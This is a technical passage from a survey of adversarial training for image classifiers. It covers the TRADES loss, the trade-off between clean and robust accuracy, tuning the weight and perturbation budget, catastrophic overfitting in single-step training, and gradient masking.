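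The penalty doesn't use labels, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images, which are much easier to collect. The disadvantage is that it also discourages improvements on images that the classifier gets wrong. If a perturbation would raise the true label's probability from 0.3 to 0.7, the penalty discourages that change as strongly as a harmful one of the same size. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists this as a known problem with TRADES and describes a later method, MART, that treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently.

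### The TRADES loss and its algorithm

For more than two labels, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a loss that compares two lists of probabilities, and move the weight outside it:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max D(p(x), p(x′)), with β = 1/λ.

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities for the clean image and p(x′) the list for the altered one. The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) writes out as a sum over the labels:

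KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) = Σₖ p(x)ₖ · log(p(x)ₖ / p(x′)ₖ).

It is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues call this extension a heuristic, and the two-label bound does not carry over to it. Suppose a perturbation lowers one of two probabilities from 0.501 to 0.499. The prediction changes, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000008, whereas the two-label penalty φ would be about 1. With KL, training therefore relies on the clean cross-entropy to keep predictions well away from an even split.

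One training step on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Compute p(x) for each clean image in a batch of 128.
2. Make a starting point x′ by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value.
3. Take ten PGD steps of 0.007 each, within a budget of 0.031, raising D(p(x), p(x′)) instead of the cross-entropy.
4. Update the parameters to lower the cross-entropy at x plus β times D(p(x), p(x′)).

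The search would fail without the noise in step 2. At x′ = x the two outputs are identical, so D is at its minimum and every slope is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image would never move. The cross-entropy that Mądry and colleagues maximise generally has a non-zero slope at the clean image, so their random start adds variety but is not strictly necessary. The TRADES noise can be tiny, about a quarter of one colour level, because the step uses only the sign of each slope. Ten steps of 0.007 are enough to cross the whole allowed range of 0.062.

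In step 4, the gradient flows through both outputs, so training can shrink the difference by making the classifier more confident on the altered image or less confident on the clean one.

TRADES also differs from the min-max loss at the start of training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports that the clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES loss in the first epochs, so its gradients are relatively stable. An untrained network gives similar outputs for almost any two images, so the penalty is small until the network has learned something.

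### The three losses on one image

A classifier choosing between two labels might give the true label a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on a perturbed version. Using the same perturbation for every method isolates the effect of the loss formula, though in practice each method would find its own.

- The clean cross-entropy is −log 0.9 = 0.105.
- The perturbed cross-entropy is −log 0.6 = 0.511.
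- The KL divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226.

The mixture averages the clean and perturbed cross-entropies, 0.105 and 0.511, which gives 0.308. The min-max loss is the perturbed cross-entropy alone, 0.511. TRADES adds β times the KL divergence, 0.226, to the clean cross-entropy, which gives 0.332 at β = 1 and 1.463 at β = 6 (both calculated from unrounded values).

These totals are on different scales, so a higher total does not mean a stricter method. The important difference is how each loss changes when one of the probabilities changes.

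| True label's probability, clean / perturbed | Mixture | Min-max | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.308 | 0.511 | 0.332 | 1.463 |
| 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.164 | 0.223 | 0.142 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 / 0.6 | 0.260 | 0.511 | 0.469 | 2.763 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

The mixture, min-max and TRADES losses all fall when the correct class gets a higher probability on the perturbed image, but they differ in how they treat the clean image. Raising only the clean image's probability to 0.99 lowers the mixture loss, even though the classifier is no more robust than before. The min-max loss does not change. The TRADES loss rises because the outputs on the two images are now further apart.

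Lowering the clean probability to 0.6 has the opposite effect on TRADES at β = 6, reducing the loss by almost two thirds. If the perturbed probability stays at 0.6, the loss is lowest at a clean probability of about 0.66 for β = 6 and about 0.83 for β = 1. TRADES with a large β therefore favours less confident predictions on clean images whenever the network can't make the perturbed prediction more confident.

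The first row also illustrates a general claim in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022), that the min-max loss is at least as large as the TRADES loss at β = 1. The paper argues that TRADES can therefore use a weight above 1 and become more robust than min-max training. With two labels, the inequality holds for any perturbation that lowers the true label's probability. The two losses are equal when the clean prediction is correct and completely certain, because the clean cross-entropy is then zero and the KL divergence reduces to −log of the true label's perturbed probability. This helps explain why *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) finds that smaller values of β bring TRADES closer to min-max training.

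### The original CIFAR-10 comparison

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained with each of the three losses on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031. Subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy gives the boundary error that this attack could find.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, published network | 87.30% | 47.04% | 12.70% | 40.26% |
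| Min-max, retrained for comparison | 85.49% | 47.66% | 14.51% | 37.83% |
| Mixture, with PGD | 85.25% | 45.89% | 14.75% | 39.36% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 11.36% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 15.08% | 28.31% |

(The published min-max network is the one that scored 45.8% in the test by Mądry and colleagues, who used different attack settings.)

In the best-known comparison, TRADES at β = 6 had robust accuracy 9.6 points higher and clean accuracy 2.4 points lower than the published min-max network. Zhang and colleagues also retrained a min-max network themselves with the same architecture, which makes it a fairer baseline. Against that network, TRADES gained 9.0 points of robust accuracy and lost only 0.6 points of clean accuracy. Almost all of the change was in boundary error, the part of robust error that the penalty is meant to reduce. Increasing the attack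 from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES only slightly, to 56.43%.

TRADES also did well against attacks that its developers had not chosen. It was the basis of the winning defence in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. The organisers scored each defence by how large a perturbation the five best attacks needed to fool it. The average perturbation needed to fool the winner was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

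Later tests support the advantage but suggest it is smaller and depends more on the settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) retrained the same architecture with TRADES and measured 85.5% clean accuracy and 53.9% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a stronger test than 20 steps of PGD. Its only change to the original recipe was a higher weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small. This returned TRADES to the top of the AutoAttack benchmark among methods that used no extra data, so tuning may explain why some of the newer losses had overtaken it.

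*Generalist++* (2025) compared min-max training with TRADES at β = 1 on two architectures. On a wide network, both methods had about 87% clean accuracy, but TRADES had 49.8% accuracy against AutoAttack and min-max training had 46.1%. On the smaller ResNet-18, TRADES was 3.6 points more accurate on clean images but 4.1 points less accurate under attack. So the 2019 result, in which TRADES at β = 1 was better on both measures, does not hold for every network.

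### What robust training uses now

Adversarial training is still the most effective practical defence, according to Lee and Chung, and the leading image classifiers mostly use TRADES. Min-max training is still a common baseline. *TASER* (2026), for example, tests a new smoothness penalty added to each method, with ten attack steps for min-max training and β = 6 for TRADES.

The current recipe comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which combined TRADES with large numbers of synthetic training images. The images come from a diffusion model, which learns from the original training set and turns noise into pictures step by step. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues followed the recipe with β = 5 and 300 million synthetic images, and reached 74% robust accuracy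 on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. They estimate that a training step with the ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the same loss and search for CIFAR. For ImageNet, where training costs more, they take only three attack steps and set β = 10. They also add a third term, which rewards the classifier when its internal representation of the perturbed image resembles the diffusion model's representation of the original with a little noise added. These are their results against AutoAttack for one type of network, a vision transformer:

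| Dataset and budget | Added term | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Yes | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | No | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Yes | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Even without the added term, the CIFAR-10 network is about 9 points more accurate on clean images and 17 points more robust than the TRADES network from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. The two networks' losses are nearly the same, so most of the improvement since 2019 must have come from other changes, such as synthetic data, longer training and newer architectures.

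Adversarial distillation changes the training target instead of the search. A small network, the student, trains on perturbed images to match the probabilities of a larger robust network, the teacher, rather than the single correct label. Lee and Chung found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. This happens when the teacher is confident about images that the student is too small to learn robustly. The student then memorises noise to match the teacher, and becomes less robust on new images. Teachers that were uncertain about those images produced better students.

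## Setting the weight and the perturbation budget

The designer of any loss with a sensitivity term has to set two numbers, the perturbation budget ε and the weight β. Gradient descent can't be used to set them, because the penalty is never negative, so the total loss is lowest when either number is zero.

Designers train several networks with different weights and perturbation budgets and compare them on validation images, which they keep out of both training and the final test. If they used the test images to choose, the selected network's test score would overstate its performance, because part of its lead would be luck.

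### How accuracy changes with the weight

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at ten values of β. They used a perturbation budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack. Their figures are for test images, but a designer would make a table like this from validation images. The last column divides the robust accuracy gained since the row above by the clean accuracy lost.

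| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

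As β grows, the model gains less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Going from β = 1 to 2 raised robust accuracy by 3.54 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.79. Going from 4 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 0.39 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.18, which is about a sixth as much gain per clean point lost. This ratio varies erratically between β = 0.4 and 1 because the changes in clean accuracy there are small compared with the variation between runs, which was 0.2 to 0.3 points.

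On MNIST, raising β over the same range lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, while robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues think clean accuracy fell so little because the digits are easier to classify. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 5 changed both accuracies by more than 5 points, although they describe TRADES as not very sensitive to β between 1 and 10. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that good settings for adversarial training depend on both the data and the network.

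### The Pareto front

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates. Along the front, a designer can improve clean accuracy only by giving up robust accuracy, and vice versa.

Minimising a weighted sum finds some points on this front but can miss others. On a graph with label error on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, classifiers with the same value of label error + β × sensitivity lie on a straight line with slope −1/β. Lowering this total slides the line towards the lower left without changing its slope, and the minimum is the last achievable point the line touches. Where the front is convex, bulging towards the lower left, every point is a minimum for some β. If the front has a dent, then for any β some point outside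 the dent has a lower total than the points inside it, so minimising the sum never finds those points.

Suppose only three classifiers are achievable:

- A has a label error of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 1.0.
- B has 0.7 for both.
- C has a label error of 1.0 and a sensitivity of 0.2.

None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. B has a lower total than A only if β is above 1.67, and a lower total than C only if β is below 0.6. No β meets both conditions, so minimizing the total never selects B, although a designer who wants a balance might prefer it. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such points unsupported.

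*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the general results. With positive weights, every exact minimiser of a weighted sum is on the Pareto front. The reverse holds only under a convexity condition, which neural networks need not satisfy. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrates that weighted sums find only the two ends of a front that is concave throughout. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) predicts concave sections in the front when one network has to resist several kinds of perturbation, because training against ℓ∞ attacks can slightly weaken its resistance to blur or colour shifts.

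One remedy, called Chebyshev scalarisation, is to minimise the largest weighted loss instead of the sum. With equal weights, the largest loss is 1.0 for A and C but 0.7 for B, so the solution is B. According to *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023), this method can recover the parts of a front that weighted sums miss.

Missing points seem to be a minor problem in practice, at least for networks that learn several tasks at once. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) compared specialised methods with plain weighted sums on language and vision tasks, and found that the sums did as well when their weights were well chosen. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments with the same result, and identifies the effort of finding good weights as the main difficulty.

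The CIFAR-10 sweep also shows little sign of a dent. At β = 0.4, robust accuracy is 0.7 points below the straight line between the results for 0.2 and 0.6, and at β = 0.8 it is 0.2 points below the line between those for 0.6 and 1. Variation between runs could explain gaps of that size. The theory also concerns exact minima of the losses, while the table contains test accuracies of networks that gradient descent only partly optimised.

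The curve through these ten results is not the true Pareto front, because other classifiers dominate points on it. The wider network from the original TRADES comparison, trained at β = 6, has higher clean and robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 at β = 3. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, also trained a ResNet-18 and reached more than 85% clean and more than 50% robust accuracy, while the TRADES ResNet-18 with about 85% clean accuracy had 48.22% robust accuracy. The sweep therefore measures the trade-off for one method, network and training set, and does not establish how much clean accuracy any robust classifier must lose.

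### Choosing the weight from the expected attacks

A point on the curve is best for a particular mix of attacked and ordinary images. If attackers alter a share p of the images, the expected error is

(1 − p) × (100% − clean accuracy) + p × (100% − robust accuracy).

For β = 1 and p = 20%, the expected error is 0.8 × 12.99% + 0.2 × 55.32% = 21.5%. The table gives this error for several mixes. It also includes a standard model with the 95.29% clean accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' wide network and an assumed robust accuracy of 0%.

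| Training | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.5% | 23.8% | 42.8% | 80.9% |
| β = 0.2 | 13.0% | 20.8% | 31.2% | 51.9% |
| β = 1 | 15.1% | 21.5% | 29.9% | 46.9% |
| β = 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 29.6% | 44.4% |
| β = 5 | 19.8% | 24.5% | 30.7% | 43.1% |

Raising β is worthwhile as long as robust accuracy rises by more than (1 − p)/p points for each point of clean accuracy lost. The threshold is 4 points when attackers alter a fifth of the images and 1 point when they alter half. In this example, the standard model is best if p is below about 13%. At p = 40%, the four robust networks are within 1.6 points of each other, so adding the term matters much more than choosing its exact weight.

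*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) criticises research on attacks and defences for considering only the cases where none or all of the images are adversarial. It argues that defending a classifier may not be worth it if attacks are rare enough, because all the defences known at the time reduced clean accuracy.

Some errors can also do more harm than others. If attackers alter 2% of images but each error they cause is 20 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the weights in the formula become 0.98 and 0.4. The best β is then the same as for p = 29% with equally harmful errors, which is β = 1 in the sweep. Conversely, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that if attacks are very unlikely and would do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

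The hardest number to estimate is p. It can change after deployment, since attackers may give up on a robust classifier or concentrate on a vulnerable one. The calculation also assumes that every attack uses the full budget and works as well as PGD.

### Why validation needs a strong attack

If the validation attack is weak, it can select a network that isn't robust. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at three weights and attacked them with both ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. These are averages over three runs:

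| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

At β = 1, the network loses nearly all of its robustness under AutoAttack. Evaluating with PGD alone would still favor β = 1 over β = 6, because clean accuracy is 7 points higher and robustness is almost the same. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two attacks' results to gradient masking, in which gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial perturbations that still exist.

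Whether a run is unstable depends partly on chance. A run counted as unstable if its accuracy against PGD was at least 8 points higher than against Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. In another set of CIFAR-100 experiments, with 256 images per batch, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at the higher weights. Smaller batches made instability more likely. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 128 in their sweep and tested only against PGD, so their figures for low β may be too favourable.

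A practical search therefore has these steps:

1. Fix the budget for testing, and decide how to weigh errors on clean and attacked images.
2. Train one network for each of several widely spaced values of β.
3. Measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy against AutoAttack on the validation images, and calculate the expected error.
4. Try more values around the best one, and retrain the winner from several random starts.
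5. Measure the chosen network once on the test images.

Step 2 takes a lot of compute because every value needs a full training run. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023) compared 19,208 configurations, which took 50,000 hours of GPU time. It found that results from faster forms of adversarial training correlate closely with those from slower ones, and that using the faster results to guide the search made it up to 2.1 times as efficient. Designers can therefore narrow the range with a faster method before training the final candidates in full.

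### Choosing the perturbation budget

The budget for testing should be based on how much an attacker can change an image where the classifier will be used, and it should be small enough that the true label stays the same. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) trains CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 but generates some illustrative images at 0.125, or about 32/255. A perturbation that large can change an image's true class, so the paper describes training against it as impossible.

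Training with a larger perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at four budgets with their fast form of adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 87.85% at 4/255, 79.90% at 8/255, 72.18% at 12/255 and 67.66% at 16/255. Robust accuracy also fell, from 66.86% to 27.12%, but each network appears to have been attacked at its own training budget. Choosing the network with the highest robust accuracy would then only select the one that faced the weakest attack, so candidates need to be tested at the same budget.

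A perturbation budget that is too small or too large for the real threat does harm. According to *Blind Adversarial Training* (2020), networks trained at a small budget fail against larger perturbations, while those trained at a large budget do worse than necessary on small perturbations and clean images. Neither is guaranteed to resist changes outside the chosen norm.

The best training budget can still differ from the test budget. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained networks at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 colour levels and attacked all of them at 8. The network trained at 4 was the most robust. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that a fixed budget is harder for a small network than for a large one, and becomes easier as a network gets more robust. It therefore adjusts the strength of the attack during training.

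Changing the training budget ε also calls for a new search over β, because ε affects the size of the penalty. For small perturbations, doubling ε doubles the gradient penalty ε‖g‖₁ and roughly quadruples the KL divergence in TRADES, which has zero gradient at the original image and so initially grows with the square of the perturbation. Keeping the old β would then give the sensitivity term much more influence.

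### Adjusting the balance during training

Some methods adjust the weight during training instead of fixing it. Robey and colleagues minimise the loss on perturbed images subject to a limit on the clean loss. The designer sets this limit, which is easier to interpret than β. During training, the weight on the clean loss rises when that loss exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) instead minimises the clean loss subject to a limit on the adversarial loss. In one experiment, the weight on the adversarial loss rose early in training and then fell almost to zero, so no single fixed value would have had the same effect. Training this way can take 2 to 5 times as many epochs as adversarial training.

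*GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recalculates the loss weights for every batch to find a direction in which a small step lowers all the losses at once. Progress stops at a Pareto-stationary point, where no such direction exists, but reaching one doesn't guarantee any particular trade-off between the losses. The paper's ResNet-50 reached 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it was also trained on extra tasks, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

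Xue, Wang and colleagues (*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, 2024) adjust the balance between the clean and adversarial losses according to the angle between their parameter gradients. If the angle is too wide, they add enough of the clean gradient to narrow it to a preset size. Otherwise, they follow the clean gradient alone. They report that the two gradients conflict more as ε grows, and that their method improves both clean and adversarial accuracy.

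Their robustness figures are hard to believe. A ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 had 74.4% accuracy against PGD at that budget and still had 70.3% at 32/255, where perturbations can change what an image shows. Against AutoPGD, a stronger version of the attack, its accuracy was 63.0% at 8/255 and 44.6% at 32/255. Gradient masking is a likely explanation. In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues saw a similar failure in networks that perform several tasks. Adjusting the task weights greatly improved robustness against PGD, but AutoPGD and an attack designed for the weighted tasks removed the benefit.

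### Setting the balance after training

A designer can also postpone choosing the weight until after training. In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) train a single network that takes the weight as an extra input. Their loss is the mixture of clean and adversarial cross-entropy in which the adversarial part has share λ, which corresponds to β = λ/(1 − λ). For each training image, they draw λ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and use the same value in the loss and as the input. Small added networks turn λ into numbers that rescale and shift the values inside each layer. The user of the trained network can set λ to any value between 0 and 1, including values that weren't used in training.

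The first version of the method worked poorly because clean and adversarial images produce different statistics inside the network. Wang and colleagues solved this by giving the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the user could then change λ to move one network from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% and 37.32%. The results were close to those of separate networks trained at each λ, and sometimes better. However, robust accuracy was measured with seven-step PGD, which is a weak test.

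*A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) argues that the added networks increase training time, memory and delay, so it adjusts the balance by rescaling noise instead. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extends a version of once-for-all training that also lets the user choose the network's size. It gives each size its own output layer, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7.71 points and clean accuracy by up to 4.71.

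An adjustable network is useful when the user can tell that attacks have become more or less likely. The user still has to choose λ from an estimate of p, because the network doesn't detect whether a particular image is adversarial.

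## Checking that sensitivity has really fallen

Robust accuracy is measured with a particular attack on a particular set of images. Training lowers the loss at the perturbations its own search finds for the training images. Other perturbations within the same budget may still change the predicted label, and the classifier may be less robust on new images. Longer or different attacks have repeatedly reduced published robust accuracies to almost zero.

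### Collapse in single-step training

Training on FGSM perturbations takes much less compute than training on PGD perturbations, because FGSM needs one gradient per image and PGD needs several. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training can work well on CIFAR-10 but can also fail completely. They trained networks with several versions of FGSM and a perturbation budget of 8/255, then attacked them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

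| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The single-step runs took about 12 minutes and the PGD run took 69. Wong and colleagues call the failure in the first and fifth rows catastrophic overfitting, and it happens suddenly. In one run from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tracked only FGSM accuracy would have concluded that robustness had doubled.

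FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the slopes of the loss stay the same throughout the budget. Training can therefore lower the loss at the FGSM image either by lowering it everywhere around the original image, as intended, or by bending the loss so that the slope at the original image no longer leads to harmful perturbations. To detect this bending, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then FGSM had been a good attack, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

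The collapse also occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Attempts to trace the failure to particular filters in deep networks were unsuccessful.

FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in training images and the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of the content. This would explain why a collapsed network is sometimes more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

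Teymourian and colleagues found that the protection can be limited to certain step sizes. After one network trained at 8/255 collapsed, its accuracy was high against an FGSM step of 6/255 but dropped sharply against a step of 2/255 in the same direction.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought random starts work by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes.

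Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD during training and then pushing every pixel value to the nearest edge of the budget. The network still reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations inside the budget were not necessary.

One explanation is that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. If a pixel value starts at +5/255 and the step moves it by −10/255, it ends at −5/255, within the budget of 8/255. With a step of 10/255, the typical change per pixel value is about 7/255, and the straight-line estimate of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start. With the full step of 8/255, it reached only 36.4%, even with early stopping.

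A random start only delays the collapse. In the same experiments, it worked up to a budget of 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. The collapse also returns with longer training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

### Preventing or reversing the collapse

Wong and colleagues detect the collapse by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch, and they stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. The network from before the drop keeps some robustness, but it has had little training. In the table above, its clean accuracy is 14 points lower than that of the network trained with a random start.

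*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead switches to PGD for a few batches when the collapse occurs. The network recovers, sometimes several times in one run, and is robust when training ends.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty equal to one minus the cosine similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, so it does not flatten the loss as a gradient penalty does. GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255. But it requires double backpropagation, which made training about three times as slow as with plain FGSM and removed most of FGSM's speed advantage.

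In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues proposed a measure of the same bending that takes much less computation. Single-step training already computes one gradient to build the perturbation and another to update the parameters. Extending the second computation back to the pixels adds almost no work, and the similarity between the two pixel gradients shows how much the slope changed along the step. In one run, this similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy against PGD visibly diverged from accuracy against FGSM.

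The training method SORA uses the two gradients to set the step size, which is 0.02/(1 − v) up to a maximum of twice the budget. Here v is close to 1 if the slope hardly changes along the step. The step size is about 5/255 when v is 0 and about 10/255 when v is 0.5. SORA then draws each pixel value's step at random between zero and this size.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout training. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting the step and reached 35.5% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 0.4% for plain FGSM training and 1.9% for each of two earlier remedies.

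In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied the parameters instead of the attack. Pan saved a network every 100 batches, together with a running average of its parameters over roughly the last 2,000 updates. Between two saved copies, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy against PGD stayed at 44–46%.

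Pan then moved the network's parameters in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy against PGD fell by about 70–77%. Pan concludes that training puts almost no pressure on the network to undo the change. The loss may look flatter here than in other experiments because Pan used label smoothing, which assigns part of the target probability to wrong labels and so keeps the loss above about 1.4 however accurate the network becomes.

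The remedy is to replace the parameters with their running average whenever accuracy against PGD on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while in the first bad epoch of each collapse it fell by at least 9.6. Pan combined this rule with a training method that penalises differences between the scores for clean and altered images. Two of four runs without the rule collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy against AutoAttack, while all four with it finished near 50.5%. The runs with the rule took about half the time of PGD training.

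The timing of the reset matters. In one run, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average was also damaged, and the run ended at 7.9%. The rule does not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Four successes are also a small sample, which Pan calculates is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

### Gradient masking

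Collapse is an example of gradient masking, because perturbations that change the label still exist but a weak attack can no longer find them by following the gradient. Pan found that a collapsing network had 86% robust accuracy against three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten steps broke it. Three steps of that size can't reach the edge of an 8/255 budget. A short check for collapse, like the one Wong and colleagues use, therefore needs steps large enough to cover the budget.

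Masking can also come from the design of a defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. The defences' developers had claimed high robustness even against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

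Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%, at the budgets their developers had chosen. These figures are for each method alone, though some developers had also combined theirs with adversarial training. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what they had reported.

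The seven defences masked their gradients in three ways, and each needed a different change to the attack.

- **Steps without a useful slope.** Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network receives the image. The filter's slope is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns zeros and PGD never moves. The attacker can run the filter normally in the forward pass and treat it as if it changed nothing in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough.
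- **Randomness.** If the defence resizes or shifts the image at random, a gradient from one random draw may not suit the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- **Very long computations.** Some defences repeatedly adjust the image before classifying it. Backpropagation through all the repetitions can produce gradients that are close to zero or extremely large. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

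A sensitivity term can cause masking without any such component. This happens when training finds parameters that make the term's own search for adversarial perturbations fail, as in catastrophic overfitting.

### Adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed a sensitivity term for ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Logits are the scores that a network produces before softmax. The method adds a penalty on the distance between the logits for a clean image and those for an altered version of it:

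L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

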